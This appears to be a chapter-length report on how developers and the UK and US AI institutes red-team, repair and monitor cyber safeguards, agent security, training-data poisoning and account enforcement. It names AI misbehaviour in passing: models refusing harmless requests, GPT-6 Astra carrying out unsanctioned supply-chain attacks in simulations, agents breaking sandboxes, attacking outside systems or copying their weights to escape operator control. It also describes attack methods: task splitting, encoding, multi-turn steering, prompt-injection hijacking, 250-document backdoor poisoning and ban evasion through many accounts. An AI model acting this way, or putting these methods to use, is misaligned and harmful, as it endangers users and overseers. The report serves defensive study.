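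In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, the section on attacks against the cyber safeguards covers Anthropic's automated attacker and the work of three private companies, but has no results from AISI or CAISI. One of the companies, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on the model and found no universal jailbreak. In ten cases its testers split a prohibited task into requests that were each allowed, without showing Fable the target or the overall aim. Six of these attempts failed. The other four produced a working exploit, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Government testers had exploited the same weakness on a smaller scale in 2025, when they hid a request in fragments of text. Splitting a whole project into separate requests is hard to stop with a classifier that reads one conversation at a time.

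Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, describes the model's cyber safeguards as about as robust as Fable 5.1's. Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. A jailbreak is that severe if it is easy to obtain, easy to turn into an attack and effective on many tasks, and if the jailbroken model adds a great deal to an attacker's abilities. The summary of these results names no government tester, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), also by Anthropic, lists the private organisations Frontier Design and METR among those that tested the model before release.

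AISI tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before their release in November, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported. The article mentions the test when discussing the model's unsafe behaviour, and testing the shared model does not necessarily involve attacking Fable's classifiers. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, described Fable's cyber safeguards as similar to those on Opus 5.5.

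A government test of those classifiers would be especially useful. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and says the safeguards are just as robust. A better classifier can achieve both, but a developer can also reduce blocks by raising the threshold for blocking, and users would have trouble telling which had happened.

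## Repairing the defences and testing them again

When testers report a jailbreak, the developer's engineers first repeat the attack to confirm that it works. They judge how dangerous it is, choose a repair and then attack the repaired system. If the repair holds, they keep the attack as a regression test, running it against later versions to check that the fault has not come back.

### Confirming and rating a report

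A useful report includes the full exchange between the attacker and the model, because engineers often can't repeat an attack from a description. OpenAI asks its private testers for these records, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Engineers also need to know how often the attack works. Language models vary their answers, so a jailbreak that succeeds once may fail the next time. Suppose that an attack works on 10% of attempts, and that an engineer tries it 20 times after a repair. Even if the repair did nothing, the chance of seeing no successes would be

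0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The engineer would have about a one in eight chance of mistaking a useless repair for a good one. With 50 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

Repeating the attack also helps show whether the model's answers would be useful to an attacker. A report by Amazon researchers led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had not exposed any of the abilities that distinguish its strongest models. These results are good evidence about the answers in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what the technique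 might have produced against harder targets.

Developers had no agreed way to rate such findings, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft that Anthropic published has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on four scores:

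- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Engineers can raise this level, for example if they can't fix the jailbreak quickly or if other open faults make it more dangerous, but they can't lower the level. However, a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, but every scanner now detects the flaw.

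The scale works better for deciding what to repair first than for measuring how strong a defence is. A technique that a trusted tester keeps confidential scores zero for ease of discovery, so a jailbreak that AISI reports privately would start with a lower total than the same jailbreak posted online. The private one is less urgent to fix, but the weakness is the same, and someone else may find it later.

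OpenAI screens universal jailbreaks by checking whether they work on several prohibited requests. It then tests the promising ones on longer hacking benchmarks and gives the highest priority to those that let the model carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it too was working with industry partners on a common rating system.

### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on why the attack got through. A patch for a single exploit makes sense if the fault is narrow and the engineers understand it. The false notes about human review, which got text past Anthropic's early classifiers, seem to have exploited a fault of this kind. Anthropic reported that it had patched the fault but didn't explain how. Training a classifier to ignore one sort of note would be quick, but attackers could invent another, so engineers need to test such a patch against many versions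 of the trick.

The developer can retrain the classifier if an attack has many variations and the classifier receives the harmful text but misjudges it. Engineers collect or generate examples of the attack, add harmless text that resembles it, and train the classifier to tell the two apart. Anthropic improved its detection systems after the government testers used ciphers and swapped characters. It said the systems could now block disguised content "regardless of encoding method", which is a strong claim given that attackers can keep inventing codes.

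After Amazon's report on Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier that, by the company's account, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also raised more false alarms. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a policy it calls a "safety margin", and it had already made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A retrained classifier may block the reported attack only because it blocks more of everything. To check this, engineers have to test it on ordinary requests as well as attacks.

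Retraining a classifier doesn't help if the harmful text never reaches it. When AISI tested OpenAI's complete products in 2025, it found settings that let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed these by changing the product's configuration. Such a fault may be easy to repair, but a team that attacks only the classifier won't find it.

Developers can counter some attacks by changing which accounts they restrict and when. This suits attacks that need many failed attempts, or that consist of requests that each look acceptable. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers high-risk, and expanded the context that its monitoring uses for those accounts. Limiting the stricter settings to these accounts keeps the model more useful for other customers, but it won't stop an attacker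 whose account doesn't look suspicious.

Redesigning the system takes the most work. Anthropic did this after government testers found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges. Training the classifiers to recognise that encoding would probably have stopped the jailbreak. But the system would probably still have judged questions and answers separately, and the next attacker could have used a different encoding.

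The company's announcement doesn't describe the new structure. But the system that Cunningham and colleagues later developed at Anthropic includes a classifier that reads each answer together with the question, which would close this gap.

A redesign takes longer than a patch and can introduce new faults. It also makes earlier test results less useful, because the testers attacked a different system. It is worthwhile when several reported flaws have the same cause, or when the defence lacks information it needs to recognise an attack. If the product is already public, the developer can patch the known exploit first and redesign the system afterwards.

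### What a retest can show

The simplest retest repeats the reported attack. OpenAI did this with a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 that its own automated search had found. The attack initially succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks and, after further repairs, on none. This is good evidence that the repairs stopped that attack. Whether they made the defence stronger against other attacks depends on how many other weaknesses there were.

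Suppose that a system has 200 weaknesses, all equally easy to find, and that the developer repairs the 12 that testers report. The next team still has 188 to find, and needs only about 6% longer to find one:

200 / 188 ≈ 1.06

If the system had only 15 weaknesses at the start, the same 12 repairs would leave three, and finding another would take five times as long. In both cases the developer could truthfully say it had fixed every reported jailbreak. Nobody knows how many weaknesses a real system has, and some are much easier to find than others. But testers can record how much work it takes to find each new jailbreak, which is better evidence of a stronger defence than the number of repairs.

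A more demanding retest varies the attack, for example by changing its wording, encoding or order of steps, and the most demanding retest looks for new attacks. When OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra, it replayed old jailbreaks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. None produced a result that counted as an exploit, and systematic variations also failed. But a search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI had to repair its defences against those as well.

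A test by FAR.AI also shows the difference between known and new attacks. In July 2026, FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cybersecurity. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 after spending more than $14,200 on each. It found one for xAI's Grok 4.5 for about $58 and one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $278.

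AISI, by contrast, had already broken GPT-5.6's cyber defences repeatedly. OpenAI made repairs between AISI's tests and FAR.AI's, which may account for part of the difference in results. AISI's team was also looking for new methods with inside access, while FAR.AI was combining publicly known ones. Blocking known methods is valuable, since an attacker with little skill will probably start with them, but it doesn't show that the defence would stop an expert.

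The people who found the original jailbreak are well placed to test the repair. They know why their attack worked, so they can quickly tell whether the engineers have blocked the method or only one version of it. They can also compare how long it takes to break the system before and after the repair. If they needed six hours before and are still failing after six days, the defence has probably improved. If they succeed again in six hours, the repair probably blocked only one version of the attack. However, the team has had time to learn the system, which could hide a real improvement. They may also keep returning to the methods they know best, so it helps to have a new team attack the system too.

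Another advantage of outside testers is that they didn't build the repair and have no launch to protect. CAISI's tests of Fable 5's old and new safeguards were a good way to measure that repair, but Anthropic published no times or success rates for either version.

Once a repair has passed, the attack becomes a regression test, because developers keep changing their systems. Retraining a classifier on new attacks can make it worse at catching old ones, and loosening it to reduce false alarms can reopen a route that engineers thought they had closed. New models also need their own checks. By late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Cyber and updates to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, all published since the original Astra card in September.

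A set of old attacks becomes a less informative test if engineers also use it for training. In 2025 OpenAI used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks both to improve its monitoring and to measure the improvement. A better score on that set might mean that the monitoring had become better at spotting jailbreaks in general, or only at spotting those examples. Engineers can reduce this problem by reserving some attacks for testing only.

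### AISI's tests of OpenAI's defences

AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse started in May 2025 and covered the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. AISI attacked prototypes of the defences, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. This work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product, and others led to changes in enforcement or further training of the classifiers.

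OpenAI reported that AISI considered the full moderation system substantially stronger than before. Towards the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and AISI set off many flags while developing one. An ordinary attacker who set off that many would probably have lost their account before finishing.

This is the best public evidence that the repair loop strengthened OpenAI's defences as a whole, because it describes how hard it had become to find new attacks. But OpenAI gave no hours or flag counts for the start or end of the work, so outsiders can't tell how much harder the attacks became. The conclusion also relies on account bans, which an attacker with many accounts could partly avoid.

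The next published result concerned GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Before OpenAI released the model in April 2026, AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for them. The attack worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including long tasks in which the model used tools. Digital Watch reported the same account from AISI in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

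OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether they worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes this to "a configuration issue in the version provided". That wording suggests that the fault was in the copy OpenAI gave AISI, although The Decoder placed it in the deployed version. A fault in the deployed version would be more worrying because it could also have affected the public product.

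OpenAI reported that its final version blocked all the verified, high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testers. It did not say whether that version also blocked AISI's jailbreak. The repair may have worked, but the public record shows only that OpenAI changed the defences after the attack. A short delay to correct the test version would have let AISI test the repair.

OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a preview and said it would continue testing before a broader release. The version it released in July 2026 had a new layer of defence on its two more capable models, Sol and Terra. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes, and if they detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI said Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous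 models.

Even so, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave its hacking skills intact. OpenAI said that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks AISI reported. It made a stronger claim about the private testers' findings, which it said it had fully mitigated. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

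The repeated successes are strong evidence that fixing each reported attack had not made new ones hard for AISI to find. The repairs may still have helped. OpenAI did not publish how long each round took, so readers can't tell whether the time needed rose from, for example, two hours to ten. AISI also had inside access that an ordinary attacker would lack.

The 2025 work on OpenAI's defences was on biology, while the 2026 work was on computer security, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same help. Comparing the two therefore also doesn't establish that the defences became worse. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring caught 94.8% of the harmful biology cases but only 80.6% of the cyber ones. Cyber defences may be harder to build without blocking legitimate work.

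In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's account of how it tested Astra's safeguards covered the company's own work and that of private organisations, but included no result from AISI.

AISI tested Astra before release, but for a different purpose. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI turned off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt on its own. It also disabled the cyber safeguards for the capability tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December. Neither study shows how long AISI would need to break the defences that ordinary users face.

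OpenAI's main published evidence of improvement is that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But OpenAI tested the models alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards of the finished product, so the result measures trained refusals, whereas AISI's results for GPT-5.6 covered the whole system.

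The comparison is also biased towards the newer model. OpenAI had automated attackers write the prompts to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly. Prompts written this way can lower a model's score a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of those making the most severe biology requests, although it gave safe answers to 94.3% of the requests in OpenAI's separate test of biological refusals. A new model with different weaknesses would do better on the old prompts even if it were no harder to jailbreak with new ones.

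OpenAI took some precautions against this. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to create training data. The company also tried automated attackers that adapted to the model's answers, and Astra resisted these better than earlier models did. These results make it likely that Astra's refusals really are stronger.

A model can also score well by refusing too much. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, scored 87.5% on the cyber test, compared with 79.8% for the more capable GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI warned that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. In tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

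## Testing the security of AI agents and the systems around them

Jailbreak defences protect the public from users who want dangerous help. An AI agent, which can read email, browse websites and take actions for its user, also needs defences that protect the user from attackers. An attacker may be a stranger who wrote a web page or sent an email that the agent reads.

In 2025, researchers at the security firm Radware found a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent for online research. Hackers could have used it to extract data from Gmail accounts linked to the agent, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025). The risk grows as agents become more useful. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that an agent that clicks and types inside a person's own browser is a more valuable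 target because it works with the same data as that person.

An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. This works for the same reason that the false notes fooled Anthropic's classifiers. But a hijacked agent can do more damage than a mistaken classifier because it can send emails, move money or run programs with its user's permissions.

The usual safeguards against misuse do little here. The attacker may want the agent to do something as routine as forwarding a file, so a classifier that looks for dangerous subjects would not flag it, and banning the account would punish the victim. Testers therefore have to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. They also have to attack the ordinary software around the model, such as the browser and the system that keeps the user logged in.

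### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent and the systems around it, while AISI tested the same product's biological safeguards. CAISI's team included specialists in computer security and in the security of AI agents. They studied the product through early access, then attacked the released version. They also used ChatGPT Agent to help look for its own vulnerabilities.

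The team found two new software flaws. At first these looked useless, because the product's other protections seemed to block attackers from exploiting them. CAISI then got past those protections by also hijacking the agent. The complete attack worked about half the time.

According to OpenAI, a sophisticated attacker could, under certain circumstances, have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during that session. The attacker could also have impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

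OpenAI didn't publish the technical details, so readers can only infer why the attack needed both parts. Most likely, the agent could do something from inside the system that an outside attacker could not. A conventional security team might have found the two flaws but given them a low priority because the protections blocked them. It would probably have treated the agent as a fixed part of the product rather than something an attacker could manipulate into helping.

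A team that specialises in testing models, by contrast, would have planted instructions and counted how often the agent obeyed them. It might never have looked for the software flaws, or realised which of the agent's actions would make them exploitable. Both teams could have written accurate reports that made the danger look minor.

A 50% success rate is high for an attack of this kind. If an attacker could try three times, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

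1 − 0.5³ ≈ 0.88

An attacker who plants instructions on a popular website needs to succeed against only some visitors. However, OpenAI didn't state how many attempts the figure was based on, or how much the attacker would have needed to know about the victim.

The quick repair was possible partly because engineers can remove the definite cause of an ordinary software flaw, and an attack that depends on a chain of steps fails when one of them is blocked. The repair probably did little to stop the agent from obeying planted instructions, which is a much harder problem. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a retest by CAISI.

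Private researchers also find serious flaws in agents. In June 2026 the security company Zenity reported an attack that gave an outsider a hidden agent with access to services the victim had already connected. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability four days later, according to SecurityWeek. CAISI's result therefore supports combining the two kinds of expertise more than it supports the idea that only a government could have found the flaw.

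### Measuring how often hijacking works

CAISI was already studying hijacking before its attack on ChatGPT Agent. In January 2025 it released *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which used AgentDojo, a public set of tests from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. Each test gives the agent a legitimate task but hides instructions for a malicious one in the material it has to read. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the malicious task.

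The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models most resistant to hijacking at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of tests. Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for this model on some of the workspace tasks and tried them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of tests. A developer that tested only with the existing attacks would have underestimated how easily its agent could be hijacked.

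The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests a real attacker might not need to know much about the victim's system.

CAISI added malicious tasks that AgentDojo had lacked: running a program from an untrusted source, stealing data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. It often got the agent to do all three. Across a group of five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the group included both a harmless email and a ransom attack. The agent often ran the malicious program, which could let an attacker do many other kinds of damage. It stole data in bulk less often, but a single success could do serious damage.

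CAISI then tried each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had had the same 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, nearly all would have succeeded at least once. Some must instead have failed every time. Repetition makes some attacks far more dangerous and hardly affects others, so a developer needs the result for each task as well as the average.

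CAISI published its improvements to AgentDojo so that others could use them. It also found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones.

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a much larger test, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. AISI helped sponsor the competition and design its scenarios, and CAISI contributed to the methods for analysing the results. In most of the scenarios, the attack had to make the agent do something harmful without showing any sign of it in its final message to the user. For example, an agent asked to check for urgent emails might mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

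*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%, and every model failed at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. But the rates also count every failed draft, including those by beginners. A real attacker could discard the failures and use the attack that worked. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models that those attacks had beaten, at least half worked again. The 0.5% rate therefore shows that successful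 attacks on Opus 4.5 were hard to find, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would resist an attack already known to work.

The sample included 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the strongest model. Against the other models, these attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. These results suggest that the companies' models share a weakness in how they follow instructions.

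Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on openly available models, but gave AISI and CAISI the full set, so the institutes can look for attacks that work across several companies' products. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security tests.

The competition has since become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026, with both institutes still involved. Newer models may be harder to hijack. The attacks collected in 2025 worked 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. But nobody had designed those attacks for Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement.

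### Guidance on securing agents

Dziemian and colleagues concluded that developers should not rely on training alone. They recommended systems that limit what an agent can do and prevent untrusted text from controlling its decisions. CAISI has been working on official guidance in this area but has not finished all the work it has announced.

In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked companies and researchers how to secure agents and measure their security. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* covers hijacking, models corrupted by poisoned training data, and agents that cause harm without an attacker's involvement. Answers were due by 9 March and were meant to inform voluntary guidelines. In February CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open-source protocols and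 research on agents' security and identity. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST planned to issue guidance under the initiative "in the coming months."

On 16 October, CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, published ten voluntary practices for reducing the risks of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* called this the first government effort to advise those who design and deploy agents on reducing these risks, so the guidelines planned in January had probably not yet appeared.

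NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to give agents only the access they need, run them on single-use infrastructure, and route their internet connections through a monitored gateway to approved destinations. The agencies also advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in these controls. The advice draws partly on CAISI's experience of testing advanced models and their safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

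The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, and some of these agents had attacked outside systems during tests. Its main definition of an incident excludes hijacking, because an agent that obeys an attacker's planted instructions has not acted on its own. The recommended controls would still help against hijacking, since an agent with few permissions can do little damage whoever is directing it.

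In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga pointed out a more practical gap. The monitoring advice covers the model and the machines and networks around it, but omits the credentials and access tokens that agents use to act in other systems. This criticism is persuasive, since CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent was dangerous largely because it gave access to websites where the user had logged in.

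NIST is also writing broader advice on the cybersecurity of AI systems. It published an initial preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* in December 2025.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with a model before its developer finishes training it. Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text from the internet, so anyone can publish material that may end up in the training data. Some of this material could create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model reads a particular phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor because they don't contain the phrase.

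In October 2025 AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), the largest study of data poisoning up to that time. The researchers trained 72 models in four sizes, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

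Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The largest models in the study trained on about 260 billion tokens, so 0.1% would be 260 million. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each:

260,000,000 / 1,680 ≈ 155,000 documents

An attacker would struggle to place that many documents in the training data, but 250 is a realistic number for one person to write.

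The experiment had important limits. The largest models had 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and the backdoor made them produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

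In another experiment, the researchers poisoned the data for a later stage of training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. They wanted the model to comply with such requests when given a trigger phrase, so anyone who knew the phrase could jailbreak it. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

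UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* says the institute released the results to encourage others to protect their models. Anthropic argued that publication helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker has to plant the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. It also argued that attackers already knew they needed to get material into the training data, which is harder than writing 250 documents. These arguments are reasonable, but inspection helps only if the developer can recognise a few hundred bad documents among an enormous number of good ones. The study gave developers a clearer warning, but better filters and backdoor detectors were left to later research.

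It also left open whether attackers could plant more complicated backdoors, such as one that makes an agent take malicious actions in certain situations. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since studied this question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

### Protecting model weights

Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Governments have an interest in preventing such theft, but there is little public evidence of how much they help.

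In September 2025 NIST said that CAISI had spent the previous year helping American developers with security risks, including those from malicious cyber actors. For details it referred readers to accounts by Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's account covers ChatGPT Agent and the biological safeguards, but doesn't mention any test of how well the company protects its model weights. CAISI or the intelligence agencies may have helped with this in secret, since a public description could assist spies.

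The October 2026 practices treat copying model weights as something an agent might do to keep itself running outside its operator's control. Limiting access and monitoring connections should also make it harder for a person to steal the weights. The practices are published advice that any company can use, so they don't show that the NSA or CISA has inspected a particular developer's defences.

The NSA has been more open about wanting to see the models, and its deputy director said in August that it wanted access to all of them, according to DiMolfetta's (2026) *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The June executive order also gives CISA a role in designing the testing framework and lets the government help choose which partners receive early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And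 Cybersecurity*. The order is meant to protect other organisations from attacks that use AI. It may also lead to closer security work with the developers, but the secrecy around the framework makes this hard to judge.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. In late 2026, the administration asked them to pause this work, and one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal it. The article also notes that the companies were still responsible for their own security.

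In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, on how to report weaknesses in AI safeguards and how defenders can use advanced models. In October 2026, AISI also published its view of the technical practices that AI developers most urgently need, along with plans for working on them with industry.

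## Monitoring use and responding to reported jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic both expect some jailbreaks to get through. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5.6 that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it tries to make them slow and laborious to find. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make a model fully resistant. A developer therefore also has to notice attacks on its public product and react quickly when one succeeds.

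### Watching messages, conversations and accounts

The narrowest kind of monitoring checks one message at a time. OpenAI does this for GPT-5.6 in two stages. A fast classifier picks out messages on sensitive subjects in biology, chemistry or computer security. A slower model then checks whether the content breaks the rules, and blocks it if the risk is high.

OpenAI checks both prompts and answers. On deliberately difficult cyber examples, the system caught 74.9% of cases from the prompt and 79.8% from the answer, but only 80.6% overall. If all three figures describe the same cases, checking the answer caught fewer than a quarter of those the prompt check missed. To catch the rest, OpenAI needs other evidence, such as what the user asked before and afterwards.

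A monitor that reads the whole conversation has some of that evidence. Kumari's *Explained* describes Crescendo, a technique Microsoft identified in which a series of harmless-looking questions gradually steers a model towards forbidden content. Microsoft found it could work in fewer than ten exchanges. A monitor that checks each message separately might flag none of them. Longer attacks also give a monitor more chances to detect them. OpenAI expects serious cyber misuse to take dozens or hundreds of turns, so an attacker has to stay unnoticed throughout.

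Attackers can get round this by spreading a project over several conversations, as Trajectory Labs' testers did with Fable 5.1. Monitoring an account over days or weeks can show that the conversations belong to one project. OpenAI uses automated systems to look for such patterns. When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may review it more closely, first automatically and sometimes by hand. Repeated attempts to combine several software flaws into one attack can count against a user even if each request could have had a defensive purpose.

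OpenAI bans accounts only as a last resort. It can also watch an account more closely, block more of its requests, remove its access to advanced biology or cyber abilities, or invite the user to apply for a programme for vetted professionals. Business customers that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product. OpenAI still calls enforcement against accounts a "coarse tool" because it sometimes affects people who are defending computer systems.

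Groups of accounts are harder to monitor because an attacker can open many accounts and use each one briefly. The developer has to work out which accounts belong together, for example from payment details, internet addresses or similar prompts. OpenAI's public description of its enforcement doesn't explain how it does this. Keeping the details secret is sensible because they would help attackers avoid detection, but it means outsiders can't tell how well the most important part of the system works.

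### What governments have contributed

The public record of government help with monitoring is little more than two short passages from September 2025. Anthropic said CAISI and AISI tested its assumptions about evidence, monitoring of the released product and rapid response, and showed where its threat models might need more support. It gave no example of an assumption that proved wrong or of a change it made as a result.

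OpenAI was a little more specific when it reported that AISI's late attacks on its biological safeguards in 2025 set off enough flags to make a ban likely. But it didn't say how many flags the attacks set off, how many lead to a ban or how long a ban takes.

OpenAI hasn't published a similar finding about the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6, which AISI often broke within hours. An automated attack can set off thousands of flags in an hour, so the time AISI needed doesn't show whether bans would have stopped an ordinary attacker.

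### How much a ban costs an attacker

Some invented numbers show what the missing figures would reveal. Suppose that an attacker needs 20,000 flagged queries to develop a jailbreak, and that the developer closes an account after 20 flags. The attacker then needs

20,000 / 20 = 1,000 accounts

This would deter most amateurs. A criminal group that could buy accounts for $10 each would pay $10,000 for 1,000 of them, which might be worth it for a jailbreak that worked on everything. The table shows how the number of accounts changes with both figures. All the numbers are invented.

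| Flagged queries needed | Ban after 5 flags | Ban after 20 flags | Ban after 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 400 accounts | 100 accounts | 20 accounts |
| 20,000 | 4,000 accounts | 1,000 accounts | 200 accounts |
| 200,000 | 40,000 accounts | 10,000 accounts | 2,000 accounts |

A stronger classifier puts the attacker in a lower row of the table, and a stricter ban puts them in a column further left. But stricter bans also ban some honest users. Suppose a security professional sets off an average of ten false flags a year, at random. If the developer bans anyone with 20 flags in a year, this person has about a 1 in 300 chance of losing their account. If the threshold is five flags, the chance is about 97%.

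The table also assumes that bans are instant. If the attacker's program sends 500 flagged queries an hour, and the developer takes two hours to ban an account after its twentieth flag, each account yields 1,020 flagged queries instead of 20, and the attacker needs only about 20 accounts. The speed of enforcement can therefore matter far more than the threshold in an automated attack. Banning after five flags would hardly change the number of accounts needed, because almost all the queries arrive during the delay.

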